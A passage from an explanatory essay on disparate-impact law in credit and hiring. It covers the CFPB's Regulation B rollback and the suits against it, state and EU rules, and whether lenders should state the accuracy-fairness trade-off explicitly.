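That regulator is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). An executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to remove disparate impact from their rules and enforcement, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections Regulation B*, written by consumer lawyers who oppose the change. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 the CFPB had told Congress it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement. The rule that removed the effects test from Regulation B has been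 in force since 21 July 2026. It states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the law behind the regulation, does not provide for disparate-impact liability.

The rule does not settle what the Act means. Black and colleagues note that courts have consistently read the Act as covering disparate impact. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued on 29 October to overturn the changes. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes this as the second such suit.

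Mortgage lenders also remain subject to the Fair Housing Act, which covers disparate impact. In hiring, the disparate-impact test is in the text of Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, so an agency cannot repeal it. An employer can lose a case even with a good business reason if it refuses to adopt an effective alternative with less disparate impact. But the federal employment regulator acts mostly on complaints and does not inspect employers routinely, so an employer has less reason than a bank to search for such alternatives in advance.

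Some states are moving the other way. In December 2025, New Jersey adopted a disparate-impact rule that covers employment and home lending. The Mortgage Bankers Association is suing to block it (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The association says the rule requires firms in housing and home lending to prove that no less discriminatory option existed, and that the safest way to comply is to consider race, which federal law forbids. No judge had ruled when Romero's report appeared. Choosing between models by their measured disparities may avoid part of that conflict, since the chosen model still applies the same formula to everyone.

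The European Union has no direct equivalent of the duty to search, but its equality directives prohibit practices that discriminate indirectly unless they are an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. A practice is hard to call necessary if a fairer model works as well. The AI Act treats credit scoring and most hiring software as high-risk. Providers of these systems must examine their training data for bias and take steps to correct it, but the Act sets no fairness metric or maximum gap. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027.

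The EU's General Data Protection Regulation already has rules on explaining fully automated decisions. In a 2025 case about an Austrian credit check, the Court of Justice held that people are entitled to a clear account of how the system used their data. A complex formula is not enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result may be. The account must let the individual understand the decision, so similar explanations across groups would not satisfy the requirement.

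### Should the exchange rate be explicit?

A bank that keeps P has chosen not to give up one point of accuracy to close six points of the gap, whether or not anyone discussed it. That is the main argument for writing the weights down. If the bank states the rate, it can compare it with its other choices, such as how far it lets a model decay, and a regulator or a board can object to it.

The objection is that protection from discrimination is a right, and a more accurate model should not excuse a firm from respecting it. Part of the law already works this way, since a US lender may not treat applicants differently by race, however much accuracy it would gain. A single rate also treats equal changes in the gap as equally valuable. Moving from P to Q and moving from R to S both close six points, but the first approves one more good borrower in group B and the second approves none. The losses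 also fall on different people, since a default costs the bank money and a refusal harms a good borrower.

Replacing the weight with a limit on disparity answers some of this, but the trade-off remains. The four-fifths rule moves the bank from R to S, which lowers accuracy by three points and narrows the gap by six. With a limit, people first decide what disparity is unacceptable, and the loss of accuracy follows from that decision. This suits requirements that the law or basic fairness makes non-negotiable, and weights can then be used to choose among the remaining models. In either case, the bank should report what it gave up and which applicants were affected, because a narrower gap doesn't show whether borrowers are better off.
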